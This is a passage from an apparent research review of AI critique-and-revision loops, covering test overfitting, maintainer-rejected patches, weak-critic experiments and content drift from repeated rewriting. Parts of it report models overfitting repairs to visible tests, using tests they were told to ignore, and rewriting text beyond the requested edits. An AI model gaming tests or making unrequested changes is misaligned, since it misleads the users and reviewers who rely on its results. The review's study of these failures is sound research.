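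*Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025) shows that security and functional correctness can improve together. Two scanners, one for security and one for general code quality, reported problems to the model over as many as ten rounds, and the loop accepted only revisions that improved the code. The share of insecure code fell by up to 32%, and functional correctness rose by up to 11%. These are the best results across several conditions, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the scanners' comments from that of the acceptance rule. Generating many revisions without comments and keeping the best might have achieved some of the same gain.

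These results seem more encouraging than the 22.9% rate of hidden defects under Chen and colleagues' tests-only rule because the studies measured different things. Tests can keep a program working while its defences weaken, since they protect only the behaviour they cover. For example, deleting validate_user_input causes a test failure only if a test submits bad input.

### Repairs that fit the given tests

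Tests can also be the main reviewer. They check correctness more directly than a scanner does, but only for the inputs they include. Researchers in automatic program repair measured this problem before language models could write useful code. A repair tool takes a faulty program and a set of tests and searches for a change that makes all the tests pass. The repair has overfitted if the repaired program passes those tests but fails others that it should pass.

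Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, studied two such tools on small programs from an introductory programming course. One tool, GenProg, deletes pieces of code or copies them from elsewhere in the program, then keeps and recombines the versions that pass more tests. Each assignment had two separate sets of tests, one written by the instructor and one generated mostly by software. The tools had access only to the instructor's tests, and the researchers checked the repairs with the other set. Repairs that passed all the instructor's tests passed a median of only 75% of the hidden ones.

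When a program initially failed many of the given tests, the tools' repairs fixed more hidden behaviour than they broke, but when it already passed most of them, the repairs were more likely to break hidden behaviour than to fix it. Late rounds of a review loop carry the same risk, because few visible faults remain to fix.

Smith and colleagues gave the tools between a quarter and all of the instructor's tests, and the repairs did better on the hidden set when the tools had more tests. Repairs based on the instructor's tests also generalized much better than repairs based on the generated ones. When the students fixed their own programs, they overfitted too, and the tools did no worse than they did. Overfitting therefore doesn't depend on a search tool's crude methods, since people who understand the assignment can also do it.

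*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea with language models on large, real software projects. For each of 449 bug reports and feature requests, a model wrote a patch (a set of code changes), and a separate system wrote a test from the description of the problem. If the patch failed the test, a loop revised the patch, or sometimes the test, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then ran the project's own tests, which the loop had not used.

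With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 220 patches failed the generated test at first. The loop got 22 of them to pass that test, but 14 of those 22 still failed the hidden tests. One of the other eight had been correct before the loop started. The loop also broke two patches that had been correct, so the net gain was five correct patches.

The loop ran only on problems where the first attempt had failed the generated test, and these were probably harder, so the 14 failures out of 22 shouldn't be compared with the 22% of patches that passed that test on the first attempt and then failed the hidden ones. The fairest measure is the net change, which was positive. The generated tests greatly overstated the improvement, but revising against them didn't make the patches worse overall.

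In one task, the revised patch fit the generated test too closely. A web page displayed stored data in Python's notation, with single quotes, instead of JSON, a common format that uses double quotes. The generated test checked one value, which the revised patch converted correctly. But when data couldn't be written as JSON, the patch displayed a placeholder for missing values, so users wouldn't have seen the data. The project's own test required the page to display the data itself.

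Hiding the test didn't help much. When the model learned only whether its patch had passed, 14 patches eventually passed, but 8 of those failed the hidden tests, leaving 6 correct instead of 8. Ahmed and colleagues also gave the loop the project's real tests for the new behaviour. Of the patches that then passed, 5.8% with Claude and 11.3% with GPT-4o broke something that had worked before. Even good tests for a new feature don't check whether the rest of the program still works, so software teams also run their old tests after every change.

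Visible tests can affect the structure of code as well as its behaviour. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) compared programs that models wrote with and without access to the tests. The models used the tests to refine their code even when told not to. In one task, models that could see the tests wrote a flat program with at most one helper function, which made the code harder to reuse. In some other cases, the program included material from the tests. The loss of structure looks like a trade-off loss because it appeared when the tests were visible. But the paper illustrates it with individual tasks, so it may be uncommon, and a short flat program is sometimes the better design.

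### Patches that maintainers would reject

A patch can pass thorough hidden tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers read 15 of its patches and found that none was ready to be merged into the project's code.

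Four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other problems such as verbose code. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing patch up to standard, about a third of the time a developer had taken to do the whole task. Most of these problems were about as common among the patches that failed the tests, so in this small sample, passing the tests was almost unrelated to the qualities the tests don't measure.

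In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches by five AI models, without telling them who had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades patches with hidden tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged, so METR adjusted the models' results for this inconsistency. After the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, and the models' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests.

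The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Other patches broke unrelated code or didn't solve the original problem. Tests can therefore miss faults even in correctness, which they are supposed to measure.

Neither study shows that testing makes the other qualities worse, because the agents submitted one version each and no reviewer sent it back. The studies measure how much a test-based reviewer would miss, which is only a precondition for harm. METR suggests that better prompts could solve many of the problems. There is also some evidence that the qualities can improve together. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, most of the progress was in code quality. Across the five models, results by the maintainers' standard seemed to improve more slowly than test results, but the difference was no longer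 statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

### Code that agents keep extending

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines how code changes over many rounds. It gives coding agents 36 problems, divided into 196 stages in total. An agent writes a program for the first stage of a problem, then has to extend its own code each time the requirements grow. In one problem, it builds a tool that searches Python files, then has to support other programming languages and more complex kinds of search. The agent never sees the tests and gets no feedback on the quality of its code.

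The researchers measured two qualities that tests don't capture. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with too many branches, and it is calculated as follows:

```
mass of a function  =  branching complexity × √(lines of code)
erosion             =  mass of functions with complexity above 10  /  mass of all functions
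```

A program with high erosion has most of its logic packed into a few large functions, which are hard to change safely. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. It wrote seven nearly identical blocks of code to handle seven options when one shared function would have been enough.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Some increase is natural when a program has to do more, so Orlanski and colleagues also examined the histories of 473 open-source projects. Erosion rose in 53% of those projects, and it grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code. The comparison is imperfect because the agents were building new programs quickly, while many of the human projects were already mature. A stage could also add a major feature, while a step in a project's history could be a small fix.

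The agents had no reviewer, so a reviewer can't have caused this decline. Adding a test suite as the reviewer might not stop it, because a test gives the same result for seven copied blocks as for one shared function. It might make the decline worse if agents patched failures in the quickest way, or it might make no difference. Rerunning SlopCodeBench with visible tests and comparing the results could settle this.

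When the prompt listed common kinds of verbose and over-engineered code to avoid, average erosion in GPT-5.5's programs fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. The agents' code started out much cleaner but generally still got worse from stage to stage, although GPT-5.4's improved. The share of stages in which GPT-5.5's code passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the three models that received this prompt, the average fall was 2.4 percentage points, and GPT-5.3 Codex's share didn't fall, so cleaner code isn't always less correct.

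## Experiments that pair models of different ability

A scanner's rules limit what it can detect. A language model acting as reviewer can also misjudge the quality it is supposed to assess, especially if it is less capable than the author model. A weak reviewer is not necessarily narrow, but experiments with weak reviewers are still relevant because they measure how much bad advice can damage a good draft and whether a capable author model can resist it.

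Most of these experiments use questions with a known right answer, have the reviewer check the answer it is given, and stop after one round. Correctness is therefore a quality the reviewer can see, though perhaps poorly, and few of the studies measured anything else.

### Reviewers that write the final answer

Zhang and Shrestha (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*. They tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) in 48 pairs, 12 for each of four subjects: mathematics, general knowledge, code and reasoning. Each model first answered the questions alone. Each model in a pair then read the other's full answer and wrote a final answer itself, with instructions to keep a correct solution and fix a wrong one. Programs graded every answer.

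When the weaker model reviewed, the final answers were significantly less accurate than the author model's own in 22 of the 48 pairs, significantly more accurate in 8 and not clearly different in 18. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.6 points. In the worst case that Zhang and Shrestha report, review by Llama-3.2-3B lowered the pass rate of Qwen3-8B's programs by 12.0 points.

The average combines gains and losses. The weaker reviewers added 1.4 points on questions that only they got right when working alone, but lost 2.5 points on questions that only the author model got right alone, and another 0.5 where both had been right or both wrong. The reviewers kept most (85%) of the right answers that only the author model had. But when the two models' accuracy differed by at least 14 points, about 30% of the questions were ones that only the stronger model could answer, compared with 14% for closer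 pairs, so the same error rate lost about twice as many of those answers.

Among closely matched pairs, success depended mainly on the reviewer leaving right answers alone. In pairs where a weaker reviewer improved on the author model, it kept 92% of the answers that only the author had right, compared with 72% in pairs where it did harm. The reviewer contributed right answers of its own about equally often in both groups.

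A stronger reviewer improved on the author model in 42 of 48 pairs, but the result beat the reviewer working alone only once. For example, Qwen3-8B raised Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score by 33.2 points, but would have scored 6.4 points higher than that working alone. A user who has both models would usually do better to ask the stronger one directly.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found a similar pattern with much more capable models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote and reviewed solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code and, again, had to write the final program. Claude's own programs passed the hidden tests 91.4% of the time. GPT-5.5's review lowered this to 82.8%, fixing 3 programs and breaking 13. Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's pass rate from 71.6% to 89.7%, still slightly below Claude's score alone. When Claude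 reviewed its own programs, it fixed 3 and broke 3.

In one of the broken programs, Claude had tracked a moving median with a sorted list. GPT-5.5 replaced the list with a different data structure, and the program failed the tests. Xiang and colleagues read some of the cases and thought helpful reviews tended to repair one detail, while harmful ones tended to discard a working design and start again. They didn't count how often each happened. Their prompt may have encouraged rewriting, since it required a complete program every time and had no separate step for deciding whether to change anything.

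### Anchoring on the draft

The stronger reviewer did worse when it saw the author's answer than when it didn't. Zhang and Shrestha attribute this to anchoring, a model's tendency to follow an answer it has read.

One of the questions was how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. Those numbers are the squares of primes, and 31² is 961, so the answer is the number of primes up to 31, which is 11. Llama-3.1-8B stopped its list of primes at 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B, the stronger model, answered 11 when it worked alone. When it reviewed Llama's answer, it correctly wrote that the primes could go up to 31, but then repeated Llama's list and answered 10.

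When the reviewer had answered a question correctly alone and the author model had got it wrong, the final answer was right only 40% of the time with a stronger reviewer and 17% with a weaker one. Most of the wrong final answers were the same as the author's wrong answer.

Zhang and Shrestha also had models review their own earlier answers, to test whether reviewing causes errors regardless of whose answer is reviewed. On a sample of questions that only the reviewer had answered correctly, models reviewing their own answers stayed right on 99.8% in mathematics and 91% in general knowledge. When the same models reviewed the other model's answers instead, they ended up right on only 65% and 44%. Most of the loss therefore came from seeing another model's answer. Prompting the reviewer to commit to its own answer before reading the draft didn't help, though in mathematics the reviewer often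 skipped that step.

Anchoring can also protect a good draft. When Zhang and Shrestha showed reviewer models both their own earlier answer and the author model's, the reviewers returned to many of their own answers, both right and wrong. When only the author model had been right, they kept its answer 53% to 60% of the time, depending on the order of the two answers, compared with 86% in an ordinary review.

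Two models worked best when they answered separately and a small program chose between their answers, using features such as the answers' length and each model's confidence. This was 2.7 points more accurate than having the weaker model review the stronger, and 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone. The program has to be trained on questions with known answers, which tasks such as essay writing don't have.

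Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, tested what a weak draft contributes when a stronger model rewrites it. They compared four scores: the weak model's draft, the strong model's answer from scratch, its revision of the draft, and its "revision" of an empty placeholder with the same format as a draft. The total gain then splits into three parts:

```
revision - draft  =  (revision - placeholder)     effect of the draft's content
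                   + (placeholder - scratch)      effect of the review format
                   + (scratch - draft)            effect of a stronger model
```

On programming problems, GPT-4o-mini's drafts passed 28.5% of the time, and Gemini Flash's revisions of them passed 78.1%. Gemini Flash scored higher, at 86.0%, when it reviewed an empty placeholder instead, so the content of the weak drafts lowered its score by 7.9 points. With a second pair of models the drop was 3.1 points, and it was larger on harder problems. On multiple-choice questions, weak drafts made no significant difference either way, and most of the gain from revision came from using a stronger model.

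Ning and colleagues suggest that code anchors a reviser more strongly than a short argument does, because a program commits the reviser to a particular structure. In their data, Gemini Flash scored only 43.1% from scratch, half of what it scored with the placeholder, an empty function that gave no help with the problem. The prompt for solving from scratch, which asked for code without explanation, may therefore have lowered its score.

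### Authors that revise in response to a weak critic

Unlike in these experiments, the reviewer in a typical review loop only comments, and the author model decides what to change. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with a critic much weaker than the author model. Qwen3-8B answered 60 problems from the American mathematics competition AIME, Qwen3-1.7B criticised each answer, and Qwen3-8B revised it. The critic solved only 40.0% of the problems itself, but its comments raised the author model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%.

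That gain is two problems, from 43 to 45. The results for a second pair of models, Phi-4-14B and the much smaller Phi-4-mini, come from more questions. Review raised the author's score from 50.5% to 52.0% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

Jin and colleagues didn't test the author model revising without comments, so they can't separate the value of the critique from the value of a second attempt. Another of their tests suggests that the second attempt mattered a good deal on IFEval. They let the author model try each task up to 16 times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model solved 77.8% of tasks without revision and 88.0% when it revised using the most harmful critiques they could find, mostly ones that had previously turned a right answer into a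 wrong one. On the science questions, it solved slightly fewer with harmful critiques (83.3%) than without revision (83.8%).

The scores also seem noisy. Jin and colleagues compared the best and worst critiques available for each number of attempts. A single attempt yields only one critique, so the two conditions should score about the same, but they differed by 5.5 points on IFEval. If chance can produce a difference that large, a gain of two AIME problems is weak evidence by itself.

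*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) compared revision with and without a critic's comments on a set of meeting-planning problems. Comments from a critic with only 0.6 billion parameters produced scores about 10 points higher. The study also compared this critic with one about fifty times larger. When the larger critic was right about an answer, the small critic's advice was typically at least not misleading, though it sometimes missed errors. The author model can still find errors that a critique misses.

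However, having the author revise doesn't guarantee a good result. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write and revise solutions to competition programming problems. One critic was Qwen2.5-Coder, a weaker programmer. Another was the same Qwen model trained with CTRL, a method that rewards a critic when the author's revised program passes its tests. The table shows results on the CodeContests benchmark, where 20.6% of GPT-4o's first drafts passed. "Fixed" and "broken" are shares of all problems.

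| Critic | After one round | Fixed / broken | After five rounds | Fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 20.2% | 3.5% / 3.9% | 19.5% | 5.2% / 6.3% |
| GPT-4o itself | 21.0% | 2.3% / 1.9% | 20.6% | 3.4% / 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder with CTRL | 23.0% | 5.0% / 2.6% | 25.5% | 7.9% / 3.0% |

GPT-4o broke more programs than it fixed when it worked with the untrained critic, although it was the stronger model and controlled every revision. The damage grew over five rounds. With the trained critic, GPT-4o broke fewer programs and fixed more, so the accuracy of the advice mattered.

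The untrained critic sometimes helped. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, it raised GPT-4o's score from 32.3% to 35.4% in one round, more than the trained critic did. On a set of easier problems, it lowered the score by a point.

Xie and colleagues also compared untrained critics of three sizes and concluded that a critic less capable than the author usually makes the code worse, but their figures don't really support this. In the three pairings where the critic was smaller than the author, the score fell 9% in one, stayed the same in another and rose 30% in the third. These are relative changes from a low starting score, so the 9% drop could be a single program out of eleven.

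*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most consistently positive result. A judge model chose up to three general areas for improvement, such as checking facts, in answers to medical and scientific questions, and wrote feedback on them. One revision by the author model then raised the average score in all eight combinations of author, judge and subject, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. But the judges were larger than the author models and had access to the grading rubric when they chose the areas. The experiment shows that a well-informed judge can help a small author model, but it did not test weak judges or judges that lacked information about what the grader measured.

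### Does it matter who revises?

These results fit the idea that the outcome depends on which model writes the revision. A weak reviewer that writes the final answer can put its own mistakes into it, whereas a stronger author model that only receives the reviewer's comments can ignore the mistaken ones and use the rest. But the studies also differ in models, tasks and prompts, so comparing them can't establish that explanation.

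*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) comes close to varying only the reviser. On a benchmark of writing tasks, smaller and larger models revised their answers in response to identical critiques. The larger models followed the critiques more closely and improved their answers more. With the reviser fixed, a larger, more capable critic didn't reliably improve the revised answers. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* similarly found that changing the size of the critic affected the final score less than changing the size of the model that wrote the draft or the one that revised it.

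Both experiments varied the reviser's ability, but neither compared revision by the draft's author with revision by the reviewer. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give a strong model's draft and a weak model's comments to both models and have each write its own revision.

Ning and colleagues' reverse experiment also complicates the explanation. In it, the weaker model of each pair reviewed and rewrote the stronger model's draft.

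| Task | Pair | Stronger model's draft | After the weaker model's revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | GPT-5-mini, Gemini Flash Lite | 77.3% | 72.2% |
| Graduate-level science questions | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o-mini | 89.9% | 57.6% |
| Expert questions in many fields | GPT-5-mini, Gemini Flash Lite | 18.0% | 16.4% |
| Expert questions in many fields | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o-mini | 41.7% | 22.0% |
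| Programming | GPT-5-mini, Gemini Flash Lite | 59.5% | 64.6% |
| Programming | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o-mini | 43.7% | 51.6% |

The multiple-choice scores fell in every case, once by 32 points. That drop is far larger than the worst that Zhang and Shrestha report, perhaps because the drafts gave only two one-line reasons for each answer, so the reviser had little reasoning to rely on. The programming scores rose even though the weaker model wrote the final version.

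Zhang and Shrestha found the opposite in code, where none of their weaker reviewers improved on the author. Ning and colleagues' prompt for solving problems from scratch produced low scores, which may explain the difference. If that prompt made strong models write worse programs than they could have, even a weak reviser would have found easy repairs. Some of those repairs may not have required programming skill. In one of Xiang and colleagues' cases, the review fixed a program just by removing formatting marks that had stopped the grader from reading it.

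A more capable reviser is also not necessarily more cautious. In *Opera* (2026), coding agents received feedback from critics during long tasks. Stronger agents solved more tasks that they would have failed without the feedback, but also failed more that they would have solved. This may be because they act on feedback more readily, even when they don't need it.

An author model that ignores its critic avoids that danger but also misses good advice. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the same model in every role on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, so differences in ability played no part. In a system with separate roles for planning, solving and reviewing, a correct and useful critique changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time. In a system where three copies of the model discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it, such a critique changed the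 answer 93.5% of the time. The separate reviewer's warnings were right more often, 86% of the time against 64%, but the discussion system solved more problems. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique lowered its accuracy, while putting the reviewer's guidance directly into the solver's working text helped somewhat. The way a system delivers criticism can therefore matter as much as which model revises the answer.

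### Correct advice and unmeasured changes

A strong author model protects its work from a weak critic mainly by recognising wrong comments. This helps less with a narrow reviewer, whose comments can all be right. The author model then has to protect a quality that no one has mentioned, such as a joke that depends on a sentence fragment. None of these experiments tested whether it can.

These experiments give some evidence about how much of a draft changes while its correctness stays the same. In Zhang and Shrestha's code tasks, the final program was identical to the author's on only 21% of the problems, although the reviewer was told to keep correct solutions. Across all four subjects, a review by the weaker model changed whether the answer was correct on just 7% of questions. Many of the altered programs therefore probably had the same test result as before. The changes could have ranged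 from a single comment to a new structure, and the scores would not show any effect on readability.

The trained critic, which improved correctness most in Xie and colleagues' study, also caused heavier rewriting. With Qwen2.5-Coder as the author, the average similarity between a program and its revision (higher means more alike) was 0.48 when the model criticised itself and 0.31 with the trained critic. Xie and colleagues see this as a strength, since some programs need a new approach. Heavier rewriting also gives every quality that the tests don't cover more chances to change.

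The experiment measured one side effect, a change in how many programs ran out of time. On LiveCodeBench, the trained critic raised the share of programs that passed from 30.5% to 33.2%, but the share that ran out of time rose from 10.5% to 16.6%. With GPT-4o as the critic, fewer programs ran out of time than before review, so revision alone doesn't explain the increase. The trained critic may have favoured slower methods. Some of the slow programs may have been fast but wrong before revision, in which case the user lost nothing. Comparing running times only for programs that passed both before and after revision would show whether the critic had made working code slower.

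## What repeated rewriting does without a critic

If rewriting alone does enough damage, it could explain the losses in reviewed loops even if the reviewer's narrowness does no harm. Researchers have measured this damage by having models rephrase, translate, polish or restructure a text without critique, sometimes for a hundred rounds.

### Telephone experiments

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tested how a text changes when a model repeatedly rewrites it, much as a message changes when children whisper it down a line. The study used six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. Each chain began with one of 20 human texts and ran for 50 steps, and at each step the model saw only the previous version. Depending on the chain, the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it.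 Programs measured each version's toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

For each model, instruction and property, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

```
final value         =  I + s·(initial value)
attractor position  =  I / (1 - s)
attractor strength  =  1 - s
```

The position is the level where the chain would eventually settle, and the strength is the fraction of the distance to that level that the chain covers in 50 steps. This applies the drift formula to a whole chain instead of a single round.

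Toxicity converged most strongly, falling quickly to almost nothing however rude the original was. The level a property settled at also depended on the model. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. These results support the idea that each model pulls a text towards its own default. But the pull was weakest when the instruction was to rephrase, which is the closest of the three to revising a draft. Under that instruction, positivity stayed close to its original spread.

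Repeated rewriting can damage facts much more than tone. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, translate short passages into another language and back into English 100 times. A judge model measured the share of statements in each version that the original supported. This share fell slightly with French and much more with Thai. One Thai chain began with a lorry driver whose load of slabs wrecked a passing car and ended with a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion. When each round went through both languages and the two models took turns at random, the supported share fell to about 6% after ten rounds and 4% after a hundred.

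Translation through Thai is a much harsher test than revision in one language. When Mohamed and colleagues had models rephrase 30 news articles instead, the loss of facts was steadier but hadn't clearly levelled off by round 100. In the translation chains, a stricter prompt preserved more facts, as did a lower temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are). With the temperature close to zero, accuracy in the French chain dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady.

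### When the text stops changing

Wording seems to settle sooner than factual content does. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) tracked 15 rounds of paraphrasing and found that models soon fell into short cycles, returning to wordings they had already used. Changing the model, the prompt or the length of the text made little difference.

With a newer model, repeated rewriting can almost stop changing the text. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 polish 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers for ten rounds, with instructions to keep every claim and number. At temperature zero, the first round changed about 6% of the characters and the last about 0.03%. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned word for word, after 2.6 rounds on average. A judge model from another company compared three versions each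 of ten abstracts, chose the final one every time and found no loss of meaning.

This is the best evidence that repeated rewriting can be harmless, but it covers only abstracts, which are short and follow a common pattern, so they have little personal voice to lose. The judge gave every final version full marks for clarity, conciseness and style, which suggests that it shared the author model's preferences. A human reader might have noticed a loss that the judge didn't.

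The difference between wording and facts fits the drift formula. A model can keep returning to its usual sentence length because it produces that length by itself. It can't recover the price of a wrecked car once the figure is gone from the text, so each lost fact stays lost unless something outside the text restores it.

### Documents after twenty edits

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each edit was paired with another that reversed it. In one case, a model split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one file in date order. Done without errors, this would have restored the original ledger. Each test ran ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and a program written for each field measured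 how much of the original content survived.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8% | 69.9% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |

Newer models preserve more content. The share that survived rose almost fivefold between the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 that Laban and colleagues tested, which are sixteen months apart. The newest models in the test date from early 2026, so current ones may do better.

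The losses slowed but didn't stop. If GPT-5.4 had kept losing content at the rate of its first round trip, about 56% would have been left after 20 edits and 5% after 100. In a longer run, 58.7% was left after 100 edits, though the score was still falling. Some content may be much more fragile than the rest and disappear early.

The damage was also uneven, which the averages don't show. Round trips that lowered a document's score by at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss, while many others left the document almost intact. With GPT-5.4, 30% of runs had at least one such drop by the sixth edit. A designer who checks a few outputs of a short loop could therefore easily see no damage.

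These figures probably overstate the damage a review loop would do. Splitting and merging a whole document was among the hardest kinds of edit, and is far more demanding than correcting three grammar errors. Models also preserved shorter documents better. GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) but only 60% of those ten times as long. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models lost almost nothing. However, giving models file-editing tools, which might have confined the changes, made the results slightly worse.

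### Meaning, stance and voice

A rewritten document can keep all its facts but no longer sound like its author. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) examined what happens when models rewrite personal narratives. The models expanded contractions, changing "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying". They also used fewer first-person words, fewer causal words such as "because", and fewer clauses that narrate events. Asking the model to preserve the writer's voice almost eliminated the decline in narrative clauses, but the rewrites still had fewer causal words.

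Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, measured how one round of polishing affects the signals readers use to judge how a writer feels. They trained a program to estimate people's ratings of a message from its text, then compared its accuracy before and after polishing. Llama-3.1-8B replaced 36% of the words and word fragments when it polished the messages. The polished messages kept 42% of the signal for toxicity and 67% of the signal for politeness, but almost all of the signal for irony, empathy, sentiment and topic. In one case, polishing turned a prediction that "some drunk moron" would start another incident into a remark that another incident was only a matter of time.

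Chen and Chen also translated the messages into German and back, using software with no preference for polite or polished prose. This changed 21% of the text but preserved at least 89% of every social signal. Based on the trend across all their tests, that much editing would have removed about 20 points of the toxicity signal, but translation removed at most 11. The amount of rewriting therefore explains only part of the loss, and the rest seems to come from the model's preference for certain kinds of messages. Losing toxicity isn't always a harm, since some users would welcome a politer message, but a complaint that no longer sounds angry may not get the same response.

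Editing can change a writer's conclusion as well. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had three models revise each one once. The students had revised their own essays using feedback from a human expert, and the models saw the same feedback, so this wasn't rewriting without critique. The students' revisions mostly changed the share of each part of speech by less than 5%. The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, and by 31% to 56% even when told to make only minimal edits.

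One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. Asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reversed the student's reasoning and left the conclusion without support.

In a separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Neutral essays were 69% more common among those who relied heavily on a model than among those who did not have one. But participants chose how much to use the model, and the heavy users had it generate much of their text, so this is weak evidence about revision.

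### How much of the loss rewriting explains

Several experiments from earlier sections compared a narrow reviewer with something close to rewriting alone, so subtracting one result from the other gives a rough estimate of the reviewer's own effect. The table covers research reports revised after a format request, answers that Kumar and colleagues had models revise for a judge that couldn't see the user's constraints, and programs revised under a scanner rule. The report figures are averages across agents.

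| Outcome | Without the narrow reviewer | With it | Share of the loss that rewriting could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of research reports | -1.0 points | -6.7 points | about 15% |
| Citation faithfulness of reports | -19.4 points | -13.5 points | all of it |
| User's constraints met | +3 points | -14 points | none |
| Runs with more hidden code defects | 12.5% | 20.8% | about 60% |

The share of the effect that rewriting alone explains ranges from none to all, so no single percentage applies to all review loops. Two of the rows are also uncertain, because Perplexity's agent dominates the citation figures and the difference in code defects could be due to chance. Without Perplexity's agent, rewriting would explain about four fifths of the citation loss. In the *CraftAlign* story experiment, rewriting explains nearly all of the untargeted changes.

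Whether rewriting harms a quality seems to depend on what preserving that quality requires. A model can damage citations and stylistic features whenever it writes a text out again, but Kumar and colleagues' models met fewer constraints only when feedback misled them.

Pan and colleagues ran no loop without critique, so we can't subtract the effect of drift from their results on college application essays. Drift could account for the missing joke in the choral speaking essay, but not for the invented friend in the GPT-4 example. It also doesn't explain well why the human scores with GPT-3.5 fell late. Drift should do most of its damage in the first round, although early repairs could have hidden that.

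### Whether critique restrains rewriting or adds to it

The subtraction assumes that a model rewrites about as much with critique as without it. Critique might instead reduce rewriting by directing the author model to particular faults. Abdulhai and colleagues found some support for this, since emotional language in the essays shifted even more when the models revised without the expert's feedback. But that feedback covered both content and wording, so a narrow reviewer might not have the same effect.

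Conservative editing also seems to help, whoever suggests the edits. When Gooding and colleagues had models improve documents over successive batches of edits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most correct edits but inserted so much text that the meaning drifted and readers' ratings fell. GPT-4o was correct less often but edited conservatively, and its improvements were more stable.

Even precise comments don't guarantee precise edits. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models complete and correct reports of what to fix in a text, such as how many words to add or delete. After up to eight revisions, the models met every requirement in 17% to nearly 100% of cases. Qwen3-32B sometimes deleted too many words and added too few. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 succeeded at least 98% of the time on every type of task, so the best current models can follow such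 reports closely. But Jiang and colleagues didn't measure unrequested changes, and a model can meet a word count exactly while replacing every sentence.

Critique can also keep a text changing after it would otherwise have settled. When GPT-5.5 was allowed to return an abstract unchanged, it soon did. Pan and colleagues' prompts required edits in every round, so returning the text unchanged was not an option.

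*Autoreason* (SHL0MS, 2026) compared loops with and without critique, starting from the same drafts. Each loop ran for 15 rounds. In one loop, the model wrote a critique and revised the document to address it. In the others, it was told only to improve the document or to make minimal improvements. Seven model judges then ranked the results alongside those of two other methods, with 5 points for first place and 1 for last, so the highest possible score was 35. Scores are comparable only within a column.

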